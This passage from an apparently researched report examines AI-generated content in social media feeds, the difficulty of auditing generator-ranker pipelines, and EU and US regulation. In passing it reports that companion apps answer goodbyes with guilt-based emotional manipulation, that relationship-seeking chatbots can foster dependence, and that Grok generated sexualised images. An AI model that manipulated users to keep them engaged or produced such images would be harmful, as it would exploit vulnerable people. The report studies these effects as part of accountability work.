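There is less evidence from actual use, and it covers several quite different products. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes an experiment by Møller and colleagues in which 680 people used various AI tools on social media. The tools increased engagement and output, but people considered the content lower in quality and less authentic. Training a ranker on engagement would capture the increase in engagement but not the drop in perceived quality and authenticity.

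*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) warns that careless use of generative AI could fill public discussion with generic, inauthentic content. Its participants had three ten-minute discussions, which is too little time to show whether people's tastes would adapt or whether they would leave.

Companion chatbots come closer to a feed generated for one person, because they write every message for a particular user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. Over four weeks, people's desire to continue began to depend less on how much they enjoyed the conversations. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots were the most appealing, but four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. If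 these results hold more widely, a developer who optimised for return visits could produce such a chatbot without intending to make anyone dependent.

Longer-term evidence is harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The study adjusted for dropouts, but it did not assign people to use the service, so unhappy people may have been more likely to keep using it.

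Some companion apps also try to keep people from leaving. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), an audit found that five of six such apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, and that these tactics increased engagement. However, the same paper describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which the control group played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the games proved more habit-forming than the companion.

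### Trust in genuine pictures

Generated pictures can lead people to believe fakes and to doubt real photographs. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort deliberately difficult pictures, and they were right only 54% of the time. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found that people recognised about 80% of real images, but only 58% of AI images of everyday scenes and 40% of those showing special scenarios. They were more likely to believe a fake than to reject a real picture, but they still rejected about one real picture in five. Participants in both studies had been told to look for fakes, which someone scrolling through a feed may not do.

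*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports a field experiment in which the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed a random group of readers how hard it is to tell real images from generated ones. Their trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations, including trust in the newspaper itself. Yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% right afterwards, and after five months slightly more of them were still subscribers. Doubt about pictures in general may therefore make a reputable source more valuable, at least to people who already read one.

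Many people may not notice where a picture came from. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. On average, demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly differed between the two images, and participants were poor at remembering the picture's origin.

### Knowledge that people share

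A personal feed can also reduce what people have in common. If two neighbours each watch 100 videos chosen at random from the same 1,000, they will have about ten in common. If the pool contains a million videos, there is about a 1% chance that they share even one. Real rankers favour popular items, so the overlap is normally larger, but there is no overlap if every video is made for a single viewer.

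Viewers may still learn the same facts from different videos, but they lose the chance that someone else will notice a mistake. The people in the persuasion experiments were bad at spotting false claims themselves, and when a video has only one viewer, nobody else can correct it in the comments.

### Why the effects may be smaller

Persuasion in laboratory studies depends on more attention than people usually give a feed. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of text conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Their AI lost its advantage when its messages were about as long as a social media post, so a caption may have little room for what made the AI persuasive. However, they note that how often people see content usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. A ranker controls how often people see content, so repetition could partly make up for the weakness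 of single items.

People also get tired of products. Downloads of Sora fell by two thirds within a few months, and about a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots. But a ranker can show bored users something else, which a single product cannot do as easily.

Forced exposure may exaggerate effects further, because experiments measure what happens to people who would never have chosen the content. If only 5% of a platform's users had a conversation like those in the persuasion experiments, an immediate effect of 12.9 points on them would average about 0.6 points across all users, and the 1.9 points left months later would average about 0.1. These averages would be consistent with the small and mixed effects found in experiments on real feeds. But the 5% who choose such conversations may be easier to persuade than paid participants, and a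 ranker that learns from engagement will keep offering them more such conversations.

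## Why these pipelines are hard to audit

To find out whether a feed misleads people or changes their tastes, an auditor first has to know what it showed them. Anyone can buy yesterday's newspaper and read what every subscriber received. An automated pipeline has no shared edition like this, and the companies that run it hold most of the other evidence.

### No two feeds are alike

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, measured how much two feeds differ when their users do the same things. They ran two automated accounts side by side, both set to the United States and watching every video to the end or for two minutes, whichever was shorter. They measured the similarity of two videos by dividing the number of hashtags on both by the number on either. The average similarity between the two feeds was 10%, about half the similarity among videos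 within a single account's feed. Across all the accounts with the same set-up, it ranged from 2% to 28%.

An auditor therefore can't conclude much from a teenager and a pensioner seeing different videos. She has to show that their feeds differ more than the feeds of two identical users do, which requires several accounts of each kind.

Generated items make auditing harder. Ordinary feeds draw from a shared pool, so an auditor who hears about a disturbing video can usually look it up the next day. But a video generated for one viewer disappears after she watches it unless somebody saves a copy. If the boot shop's advertisement promised one customer a discount the shop never offered, the owner might find the price and the picture in her catalogue but not the sentence the customer read.

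### Systems that change during the study

In March 2023 Elon Musk said that X would update its recommendation algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours" (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). Mosnar and colleagues spent five months on their TikTok study, long enough for a ranker updated at the pace Musk described to change at least 75 times.

In the TikTok study, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat earlier audits, including one by Boeker and Urman that was more than three and a half years old. Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator affected the feed more than any other user action, while Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. A change in TikTok's ranker could explain the difference, but its content and website had changed too. The earlier accounts had looked for videos about a sports event that was long over by the time of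 the new study, and the structure of TikTok's web pages changed several times while that study was running.

A company can rewrite a generator's prompt at any time. An audit report describes a pipeline as it was on certain dates, and the company may have replaced parts of it before the report comes out.

### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

Suppose a generator makes harmful items 0.1% of the time. It passes because its developer had set a limit of 1%. Another company tests its ranker on a catalogue of human-made items that contains nothing like these harmful items. The ranker also passes, because the company finds no sign that it favours harmful content.

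When the two companies connect their systems, the ranker turns out to give each harmful item 50 times the exposure of an ordinary one. If p is the harmful share of what the generator makes and k is the extra exposure, then:

harmful share of what people see = p · k ÷ (p · k + 1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and k = 50, this comes to 0.05 ÷ 1.049, or about 4.8%. A batch of 100,000 items would then contain 100 harmful ones. If each ordinary item gets 100 views and each harmful one gets 5,000, the harmful items get 500,000 of the 10.49 million views.

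Both tests were accurate, but neither could have revealed this result. To find it, someone would have had to feed the generator's real output into the live ranker and count views instead of items.

It is also unclear who caused the harm. Harmful items would fall to about 0.5% of what people see if the generator's developer cut their share of its output to 0.01%, or to 0.1% if the ranker's owner removed the extra exposure. Each company could prevent most of the harm, so each can blame the other. REI, Meta and a photo supplier were all involved in the advertisement with the two-handlebar bicycle.

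Even within one company, an item passes through many systems. Bekavac and Mayer followed a single reply through X's code. It came from one of about 35 sources, passed filters for age and duplicates, and was labeled by external services. A ranking model then made 15 predictions about it, two further rules lowered its score, and any of four more filters could still have removed it. Someone who saw only the finished feed could not tell which of these steps had put the reply there or kept it out.

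### Rare harms and very large audiences

Suppose a harm occurs in one of every 100,000 impressions, where an impression is one showing of an item to one person. If an auditor samples n impressions at random, her chance of seeing the harm at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This reaches 95% when n is about 300,000. Over a billion impressions, the same harm happens 10,000 times.

Published audits are far smaller. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts and collected about 60 recommended videos for each, or 1,500 in all. That suited a study of political personalisation, but such a sample would have only a 1.5% chance of containing our rare harm. If it contained none, the auditor could rule out only rates above roughly one in 500. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok advertising and minors, has 2,341 items in its largest dataset,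 including 534 advertisements.

If a harm appears in about one of every 100,000 videos, an auditor who watches 300,000 should expect about three sightings, too few to tell whether the harm is becoming more common. At 30 seconds a video, watching that many would take one account 2,500 hours, though she could divide the videos among 300 accounts. To estimate the rate with a standard error of about 20%, she would need around 25 sightings and 2.5 million impressions.

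The calculation also assumes that every user is equally likely to see the harm. In the chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues, the harm reached the few users who would reward it. If our harm reached only one user in 1,000, each of them would see it in about one in 100 impressions. An auditor who imitated average users could watch millions of videos and find nothing, while one who knew how to imitate the affected users would need only about 300 impressions to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

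### The comparison only the company can make

Even after finding a harmful item in a feed, an auditor needs to know what the same people would have seen and done without the pipeline to show that it made matters worse. Platforms learn something close to this when they test rankers on their own users, but Pappalardo and colleagues note that outsiders have only restricted access to the results.

Outsiders have developed several ways to work around these obstacles. Each answers some questions and leaves others open.

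| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | What a feed shows a user who behaves in a known way | What real people see, or why |
| Donated user data | What real people saw and did | What they would have seen otherwise |
| Browser extensions | How a changed feed affects people | How the ranker works, or what happens in apps |
| Published code | Which steps exist and in what order | What the system does with live data |
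| Internal experiments | What the pipeline causes | Effects that also reach the comparison group |
| Detectors of AI content | Roughly how much content is generated | Whether a particular item is, with certainty |

### Test accounts

A test account, often called a sock puppet, is a software-controlled account that imitates a user. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) explains that such accounts show what a ranker recommends by default, without the influence of a real person's habits.

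The study by Mosnar and colleagues is one of the best recent examples, largely because it documents what went wrong. Each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. One account in every pair changed one thing, such as its location, how long it watched or whether it liked certain videos. The researchers published their code and data, whereas those of the earlier studies were published only in part or not at all. One of those studies even had its accounts spend less time on the videos they were supposed to like than on the others.

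Afterwards the researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. The finding that watching now matters more than following may therefore mean only that TikTok never registered the follows. Without the data request, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt that finding.

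Their results also depended on how they measured similarity. With the strict hashtag measure, feeds in different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds in the same country, except for the German account's feeds. With a looser measure that counted any matching hashtag, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the same country. An auditor could use the same videos to report that location changes almost everything or that it makes a moderate difference.

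Platforms try to remove the automated accounts that researchers use for audits, because people also use such accounts for fraud and propaganda. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the researchers gave up. They suspect the problem was their proxy servers, which were supposed to make each account appear to be in a chosen country but were sometimes located elsewhere.

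Other researchers have solved some of these problems. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used computers physically in the country and used each account for only one run, so that earlier viewing could not affect later results. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* developed a way to audit TikTok's mobile app, which avoids the website's missing likes. TikTok plays each video as soon as it loads and may count this as watching, so the study of TikTok comments found a way to collect recommendations without playing the videos.

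Test accounts would be least reliable for a feed that generates items for each viewer. If the generator adapts to viewing history, it will make videos to fit the test account's history, which may not resemble any real person's. The auditor would learn what the pipeline can produce, but not how often it produces such videos for real people.

### Donated user data

Real users can supply data that test accounts can't. In some places they have a legal right to a copy of the data a platform holds on them, which they can pass to researchers. Mosnar and colleagues describe a study by Vombatkere and colleagues that combined donated TikTok histories with test accounts. It estimated that only 30% to 50% of the videos in a feed were there because of the user's interests and past behaviour. The combination is stronger than either method alone, since the histories show what people really watched and the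 accounts help explain why. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reports that it also let the researchers study how TikTok balances videos a user is known to like against new ones. But Mosnar and colleagues could not get the study's code, so they worked from its written description.

Few people donate their data. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 people who had completed a survey about TikTok. Of these, 430 signed up, but 203 never came back, probably because they were worried about privacy. That leaves at most 227 donors, or 14% of those invited. People who share their viewing history may differ from those who don't, especially if the study concerns something embarrassing.

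A donated history also contains only what the platform chose to record. A link may be enough for an uploaded video, which the researcher can open, but it is useless for a video made for one viewer if the company has deleted the file. No history lists the thousands of items that the ranker evaluated but did not show.

### Extensions that change the feed

Piccardi and colleagues altered feeds on X with a browser extension, which runs on the user's own computer. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to run such experiments without a platform's help. Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a feed to find out what effects a change has.

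*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment here, which ran on Facebook, X and Reddit. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed the extension. The researchers assigned each person to one of five altered feeds or to a control group twice the size of each other group. Unlike earlier extensions, this one could also add posts that the platform had not sent.

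Only 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it on 10 January. If an altered feed annoyed some people enough that they removed the extension, those who stayed would no longer be a fair comparison with the control group. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop computer, so the results may not apply to people who use only their phones.

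An extension can work only with what reaches the browser. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a later version of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues, explains that X sent its feed in batches of 35 posts, five of them advertisements. Their extension could move a post up or down within a batch, but it could not detect which posts X had rejected earlier.

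Unlike the other outside methods, a browser extension could save each generated item as it appears, before anyone deletes it. But it can't save anything that a person watches in a phone app.

### What X's published code reveals

All the methods so far involve inferring how a system works from its output. Reading the code seems more direct, but auditors rarely have access to it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one, on news apps, had examined source code. The main exception is X, which has published parts of its ranking code several times since March 2023.

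Even when a company publishes its weights, readers may disagree about what they are. The first release disclosed some of the weights in the scoring formula. According to Bekavac and Mayer, a reply counted as much as 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted as much as 150. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) gives these values as 27 and 75 retweets. Both accounts can't be right, because if 75 retweets equal 150 likes, then 27 likes equal 13.5 retweets, not 27.

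The weights also went out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that the company had already changed the published file once. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, points out that the release lacked the trained models and the data.

Bekavac and Mayer audited a version that X published in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the code that assembles the feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They also checked that the code they were reading could still run. They sorted the components into four classes:

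| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours drop out |
| II | The rule, but not the values in use | The weights in the scoring formula |
| III | That the code calls another system, and what comes back | The ranking model |
| IV | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances to appear |

They found 13 dead ends, places where running code depends on something X did not publish. Most of the important decisions depend on these missing pieces. For example, the release sets all 30 of its weights to zero until X's servers supply the real values, so with the published settings every post would score zero. In the walker's feed described earlier, the same predictions put the angry post at the top or the bottom depending on the weights, so nobody can tell from this code whether X rewards anger.

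The code also gives posts labels from Grok, including "spam", "low quality" and a "slop score". X has not published the definitions, the prompts or the error rates. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the slop score catches machine-made posts or just posts that Grok rates as bad. She also can't tell whether X uses the score, since the Grok labels are off by default in the published code.

The releases have still been useful. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of accounts with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, which proves that X had linked reach to payment. By 2025 those multipliers had been removed or no longer ran, but the ranking model still received an author's checkmark as an input. The preference for paying accounts may have disappeared, or the model may have learned its own. A researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's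 *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also considers the newer, Grok-based ranker less transparent than it first appears.

Published code can also mislead people who read it carefully. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that seemed to be missing but belonged to code that no longer runs. Among them were filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, which could have led a less careful auditor to report that X was secretly suppressing its rivals.

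Their audit does not cover the rewritten code that X began to publish in January 2026. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that this release was "redacted" and that nobody could use it for an audit. The release had no trained model, and X withheld the weights "for security reasons". According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, readers could see that X counts a reply in a post's favour and a block against it, but not by how much.

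Musk promised to release new source code for X's algorithm every four weeks, with notes explaining each change, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A copy of the code from after the 15 May update shows only three sets of changes, although that schedule would have produced about five. The notes that X (2026) published with the May update describe a small, two-layer trained model that anyone can run. This is not the model that ranks posts on X. Outsiders can use it to learn how the ranker processes a post, but its scores may be quite different from the real ones.

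X went further in August 2026, when it published its core ranking code and its filters for problematic posts, Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub*. He adds that some parts will run outside X, but he does not list the production weights or the training data among the contents. X also introduced a tool that shows people "labels applied to their account or posts that might limit visibility", according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today. Only people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can use it. If enough of them shared their results, researchers could study which kinds of accounts get which labels, and that may prove more useful than the code.

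Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the running system (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Such a check would remove one of the most serious objections to treating the releases as evidence.

X has a reasonable argument for withholding some of this. A spammer who knows a filter's threshold can stay just below it, and a content farm with the real weights could test its videos before uploading them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that security and trade secrets explain some of the gaps, but object that outsiders can't judge which gaps these reasons justify.

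### Experiments inside the company

Only the company running a pipeline can switch off part of it for a random group of users. Twitter's comparison of ranked and chronological feeds and Meta's experiments during the 2020 election are still the best published examples, but both tested only rankers.

A pipeline that also generates content needs four groups, because the generator and the ranker may do more harm together than either does alone. With the numbers from the earlier example, and assuming that human-made items include none of the harmful kind, the groups would see:

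| | Items in random order | Items in ranked order |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made items only | 0% harmful | 0% harmful |
| Generated items | 0.1% harmful | 4.8% harmful |

A company that switched off only the ranker would attribute almost all of the harm to the ranker, but if it switched off only the generator, it would attribute all of the harm to the generator. It could see that the harm comes from the combination by comparing four groups: both systems on, only the ranker on, only the generator on, and both off.

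The company also has plenty of data. If one million people in a test group each see 100 items a day, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 impressions happens about 1,000 times a day. An outside auditor would need 300,000 impressions for a good chance of seeing it at least once. But the company will count the harm only if it has decided to look for it, and tests designed to compare engagement may not record it.

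### Detectors and their errors

Any audit of AI content has to establish which items are AI-generated, and both people and software make mistakes in doing so. A detector's detection rate is the share of AI-generated items it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of human-made items it wrongly flags.

In the picture study described earlier, people detected 58% of generated everyday scenes and wrongly flagged about 20% of real pictures. The table compares them with a hypothetical program that detects 95% of generated items and wrongly flags 2% of real ones.

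| Generated share of the feed | Share people would flag | Share of their flags that are right | Share the program would flag | Share of its flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.9% | 13% | 6.7% | 71% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 42% | 20.6% | 92% |
| 50% | 39.0% | 74% | 48.5% | 98% |

When the generated share quadruples from 5% to 20%, the share that people flag rises by only about a quarter, so counting by eye can miss most of a large increase. Kapwing's reviewers looked for obviously generated videos, which should have reduced their false alarms but caused them to miss more generated videos.

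An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the people in the second row, this gives (27.6 − 20) ÷ (58 − 20), or 20%, which is right. The correction fails if the rates are out of date. Suppose a new generator makes more realistic videos and the program now catches only 60% of them. In a feed with 20% generated videos, it flags 13.6%, and an auditor who still assumes a detection rate of 95% calculates a true share of about 12.5%. If the feed had 15% the year before, she would report a fall when the share had risen. A detector's error rates vary by generator, so an auditor has to keep measuring them on new examples whose origin she knows.

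Detection errors can distort findings about ranking. If a detector misses the most realistic generated videos and these are also the most popular, the auditor will attribute their views to human-made videos and underestimate how much the ranker favours generated content.

The problem is worse for single items, especially when an auditor is looking for something rare. In a sample of 300,000 impressions with three harmful items, software with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 3,000 harmless ones. Someone would have to look through everything flagged to find the three, if the software had caught them at all. Even a detector with a low average error rate can flag posts that a person wrote entirely herself, and she is harmed if the platform limits her account's reach as a result.

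### The records an auditor would need

A company that runs its own generator does not have to guess which items came from it. It could record this when it makes them, along with most of the other facts that outsiders now try to reconstruct. To follow an item from its creation to its effect on the next model, an auditor would need records from every stage:

| Stage | What to record | What an auditor could find out |
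|---|---|---|
| Making | The item, the generator's version, the full prompt, any source material and the versions it rejected | What the generator made, and on whose instructions |
| Checking | Each filter's version, score and threshold, and any decision by a person | What let the item through |
| Ranking | The shortlist, predictions, weights and labels, and the ranker's version | Why it beat the alternatives |
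| Showing | The time, the position, the experiment group and a coded identity for the viewer | Who saw it, and whom to compare them with |
| Learning | The responses, and which training runs used them | How it changed later items |

Even with complete logs from the generator's developer and the platform, an auditor could not match them unless both logs used the same identifier for each item. Bekavac and Mayer draw on earlier work on "decision provenance", which holds that accountability depends on tracing data as it moves between systems and organisations, and that inspecting a single model is not enough.

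They also list what X would have to add to its releases: Grok's prompts, its accuracy for each label, the weights in use, and a list of which code runs, all updated whenever the live system changes. Even then, an auditor would need the stored labels, because a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. For the same reason, keeping the prompt used to generate an item does not replace keeping the item itself.

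Storage costs money, but the amount is manageable. A kilobyte of data for each of a billion impressions comes to one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. If every impression were a different ten-megabyte video, the copies would take up 10,000 terabytes. A random sample of one in 1,000 would reduce this to ten terabytes and still include about ten cases of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 impressions. The company could add every item that someone complained about if it kept all items long enough for people to complain.

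Privacy is a harder problem, because a log of everything a person watched can reveal her health, politics and fears. X's code shows how easily such a log becomes sensitive. Grok can label posts as left, right or neutral, and the code can log how many of each a user received. A comment in the code says the label is only for tracking and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this, but they couldn't tell whether any unpublished system uses the counts. An auditor's copy of the log could leave out private messages and IP addresses, as the platform for donated TikTok data did, but a long viewing history may still identify someone.

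Records of past decisions also can't always show what the ranker would have done with a different item. To test that, the company would have to keep old versions of its models usable. An auditor could then submit two posts that differ in one respect and compare their scores. Bekavac and Mayer suggest comparing posts with and without the blue checkmark, and the same test would work for a human-made picture and a generated copy. X's newer ranker is well suited to this test because, according to X's notes, it scores each post independently of the others in the batch.

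None of this would show what people would have watched, bought or believed without the generator. The company has to set aside a comparison group before launch, because once everyone has used the new feed for a year, there is nobody left to compare them with.

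## What the law requires and who is liable

Most rules on harmful content assume that a company has one role. A publisher chooses what to print and is liable for it. A host stores what other people write and is usually liable only if it ignores a problem it knows about. The maker of a word processor is not normally liable for what people write with it. A company that generates an item, ranks it and shows it to someone has all three roles at once.

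If the boot shop's owner writes an advertisement falsely claiming that her boots are waterproof, she is the obvious person to sue. But if Meta's generator added the claim overnight, Meta helped write the advertisement and also used its ranker to choose who saw it. Meta's terms make advertisers solely responsible for such edits, but a customer who bought the boots never agreed to those terms.

### The Digital Services Act

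The most detailed duties on ranked feeds are in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. Its strictest rules apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that these duties concern the machinery of a platform, so the question is whether its ranker, advertising auction and interface together spread harmful material at scale. Five of the duties matter most for automated pipelines:

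- *Risk assessment (Article 34).* At least once a year, platforms must assess the systemic risks that come from their service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". They must also do so before launching anything likely to have a critical impact on those risks, which include illegal content and harm to elections, minors and mental well-being. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reprints the list of factors to consider, among them recommender systems, "any other relevant algorithmic system" and the systems that select advertisements.
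- *Mitigation (Article 35).* Platforms must reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing the ranker. One measure on the Act's list is to mark generated or manipulated pictures, audio and video that could pass for real.
- *Independent audit (Article 37).* Every year, platforms pay an outside auditor to check whether they comply. If the result isn't positive, they have a month to report what they will change or why they won't.
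- *A feed without profiling (Article 38).* Users must have at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiles of them.
- *Access to data (Article 40).* Regulators can require a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, though a platform can ask for changes to a request that threatens its security or trade secrets.

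Article 40 is the most promising for the audits in the previous section, because it could give researchers records that no test account can collect. Article 38 has had little effect so far, at least on TikTok. An EU official said that only 0.2% of its users choose the feed without profiling, according to the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026). The option would also do less in a pipeline with a generator, because switching off profiling changes how the platform selects items for a user, but the generator may still have learned what to make from everyone else's clicks.

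### Transparency duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates generators more directly. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* describes Article 50 of the Act as containing four separate obligations. Some fall on providers, which develop AI systems, and others on deployers, which use them in their work.

| Duty under Article 50 | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
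| Mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes and generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026 through a law called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, but left most of Article 50 unchanged. Only the deadline for the duty to mark output moved. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that generators on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. All four Article 50 duties therefore apply in December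 2026. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, nobody has to label content published before the rules began.

Meta, as provider, must ensure that machines can recognise the boot shop's picture as AI-generated. The owner, as deployer, must disclose this only if the picture is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. A redrawn boot might qualify, but an imaginary hillside probably wouldn't.

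The rule on public-interest text exempts a publisher from disclosing that a machine wrote an article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A closed pipeline that publishes news could not use this exemption because nobody reviews its articles. However, Article 50 doesn't restrict how a ranker treats generated items or whether a generator trains on clicks.

### What the Commission has enforced

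The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, by early December 2026 the Commission had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but had fined only three companies: the online retailers AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), and X (€120 million). Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake.

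The table shows the cases closest to automated pipelines, as they stood on 3 December 2026.

| Company | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| X | Deceptive design, advertising transparency, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine, December 2025; action plan approved, July 2026 |
| X | Grok on the platform | Case opened January 2026, undecided |
| X | The Grok-based ranker | Added in January 2026 to a case from 2023, undecided |
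| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Repetitive recommendations in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |

The Grok case began after X users asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, before X restricted the feature on 8 January. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed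 the risks before deploying Grok.

On the same day, the Commission extended its older case to cover X's move to a ranker based on Grok. It is therefore investigating the same company's generator and ranker in separate proceedings. In July it approved X's plan for complying with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but the Grok case remains open.

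The European Commission has made two findings about how TikTok's app holds attention. In February it objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). On 6 November the Commission objected to the system that ranks videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that users who interact with videos about sadness or body image are shown more of them, which can harm vulnerable people.

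*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called the accusation EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based ranker. The officials spent two and a half years developing their methods, obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos. One said they did not need the exact algorithm. The officials found that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while.

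TikTok had already identified the risk in its own assessment, but *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows how little can be learned from that assessment. TikTok rated the risk only as part of a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use. It rated the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. But its main safeguard spaces out videos that break no rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether that safeguard works.

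The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time as a signal, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. Requiring this could also affect what people make for the feed and what any generator that learns from the feed's results produces. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok rejects the Commission's findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok can still contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

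The findings against Meta are also preliminary, although the headline of MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) says that Instagram and Facebook "violate" the law. The July finding concerns infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The December finding, which concerns scam advertisements, is closer to the boot shop's situation. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* describes millions of deceptive advertisements with billions of impressions, some of which used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. The Commission has not claimed that Meta's own tools made the advertisements.

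If it confirms any of these findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It hasn't yet fined any platform over an engagement-based ranker.

### Section 230 and content a platform makes

American platforms have much broader protection from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". If a user posts a lie about her neighbour, the neighbour can sue her but generally not the platform.

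The protection covers only information provided by "another" information content provider, which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A platform whose generator writes a post therefore seems to be a content provider itself, even if a user supplied the prompt. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the Court decided the case without settling the point.

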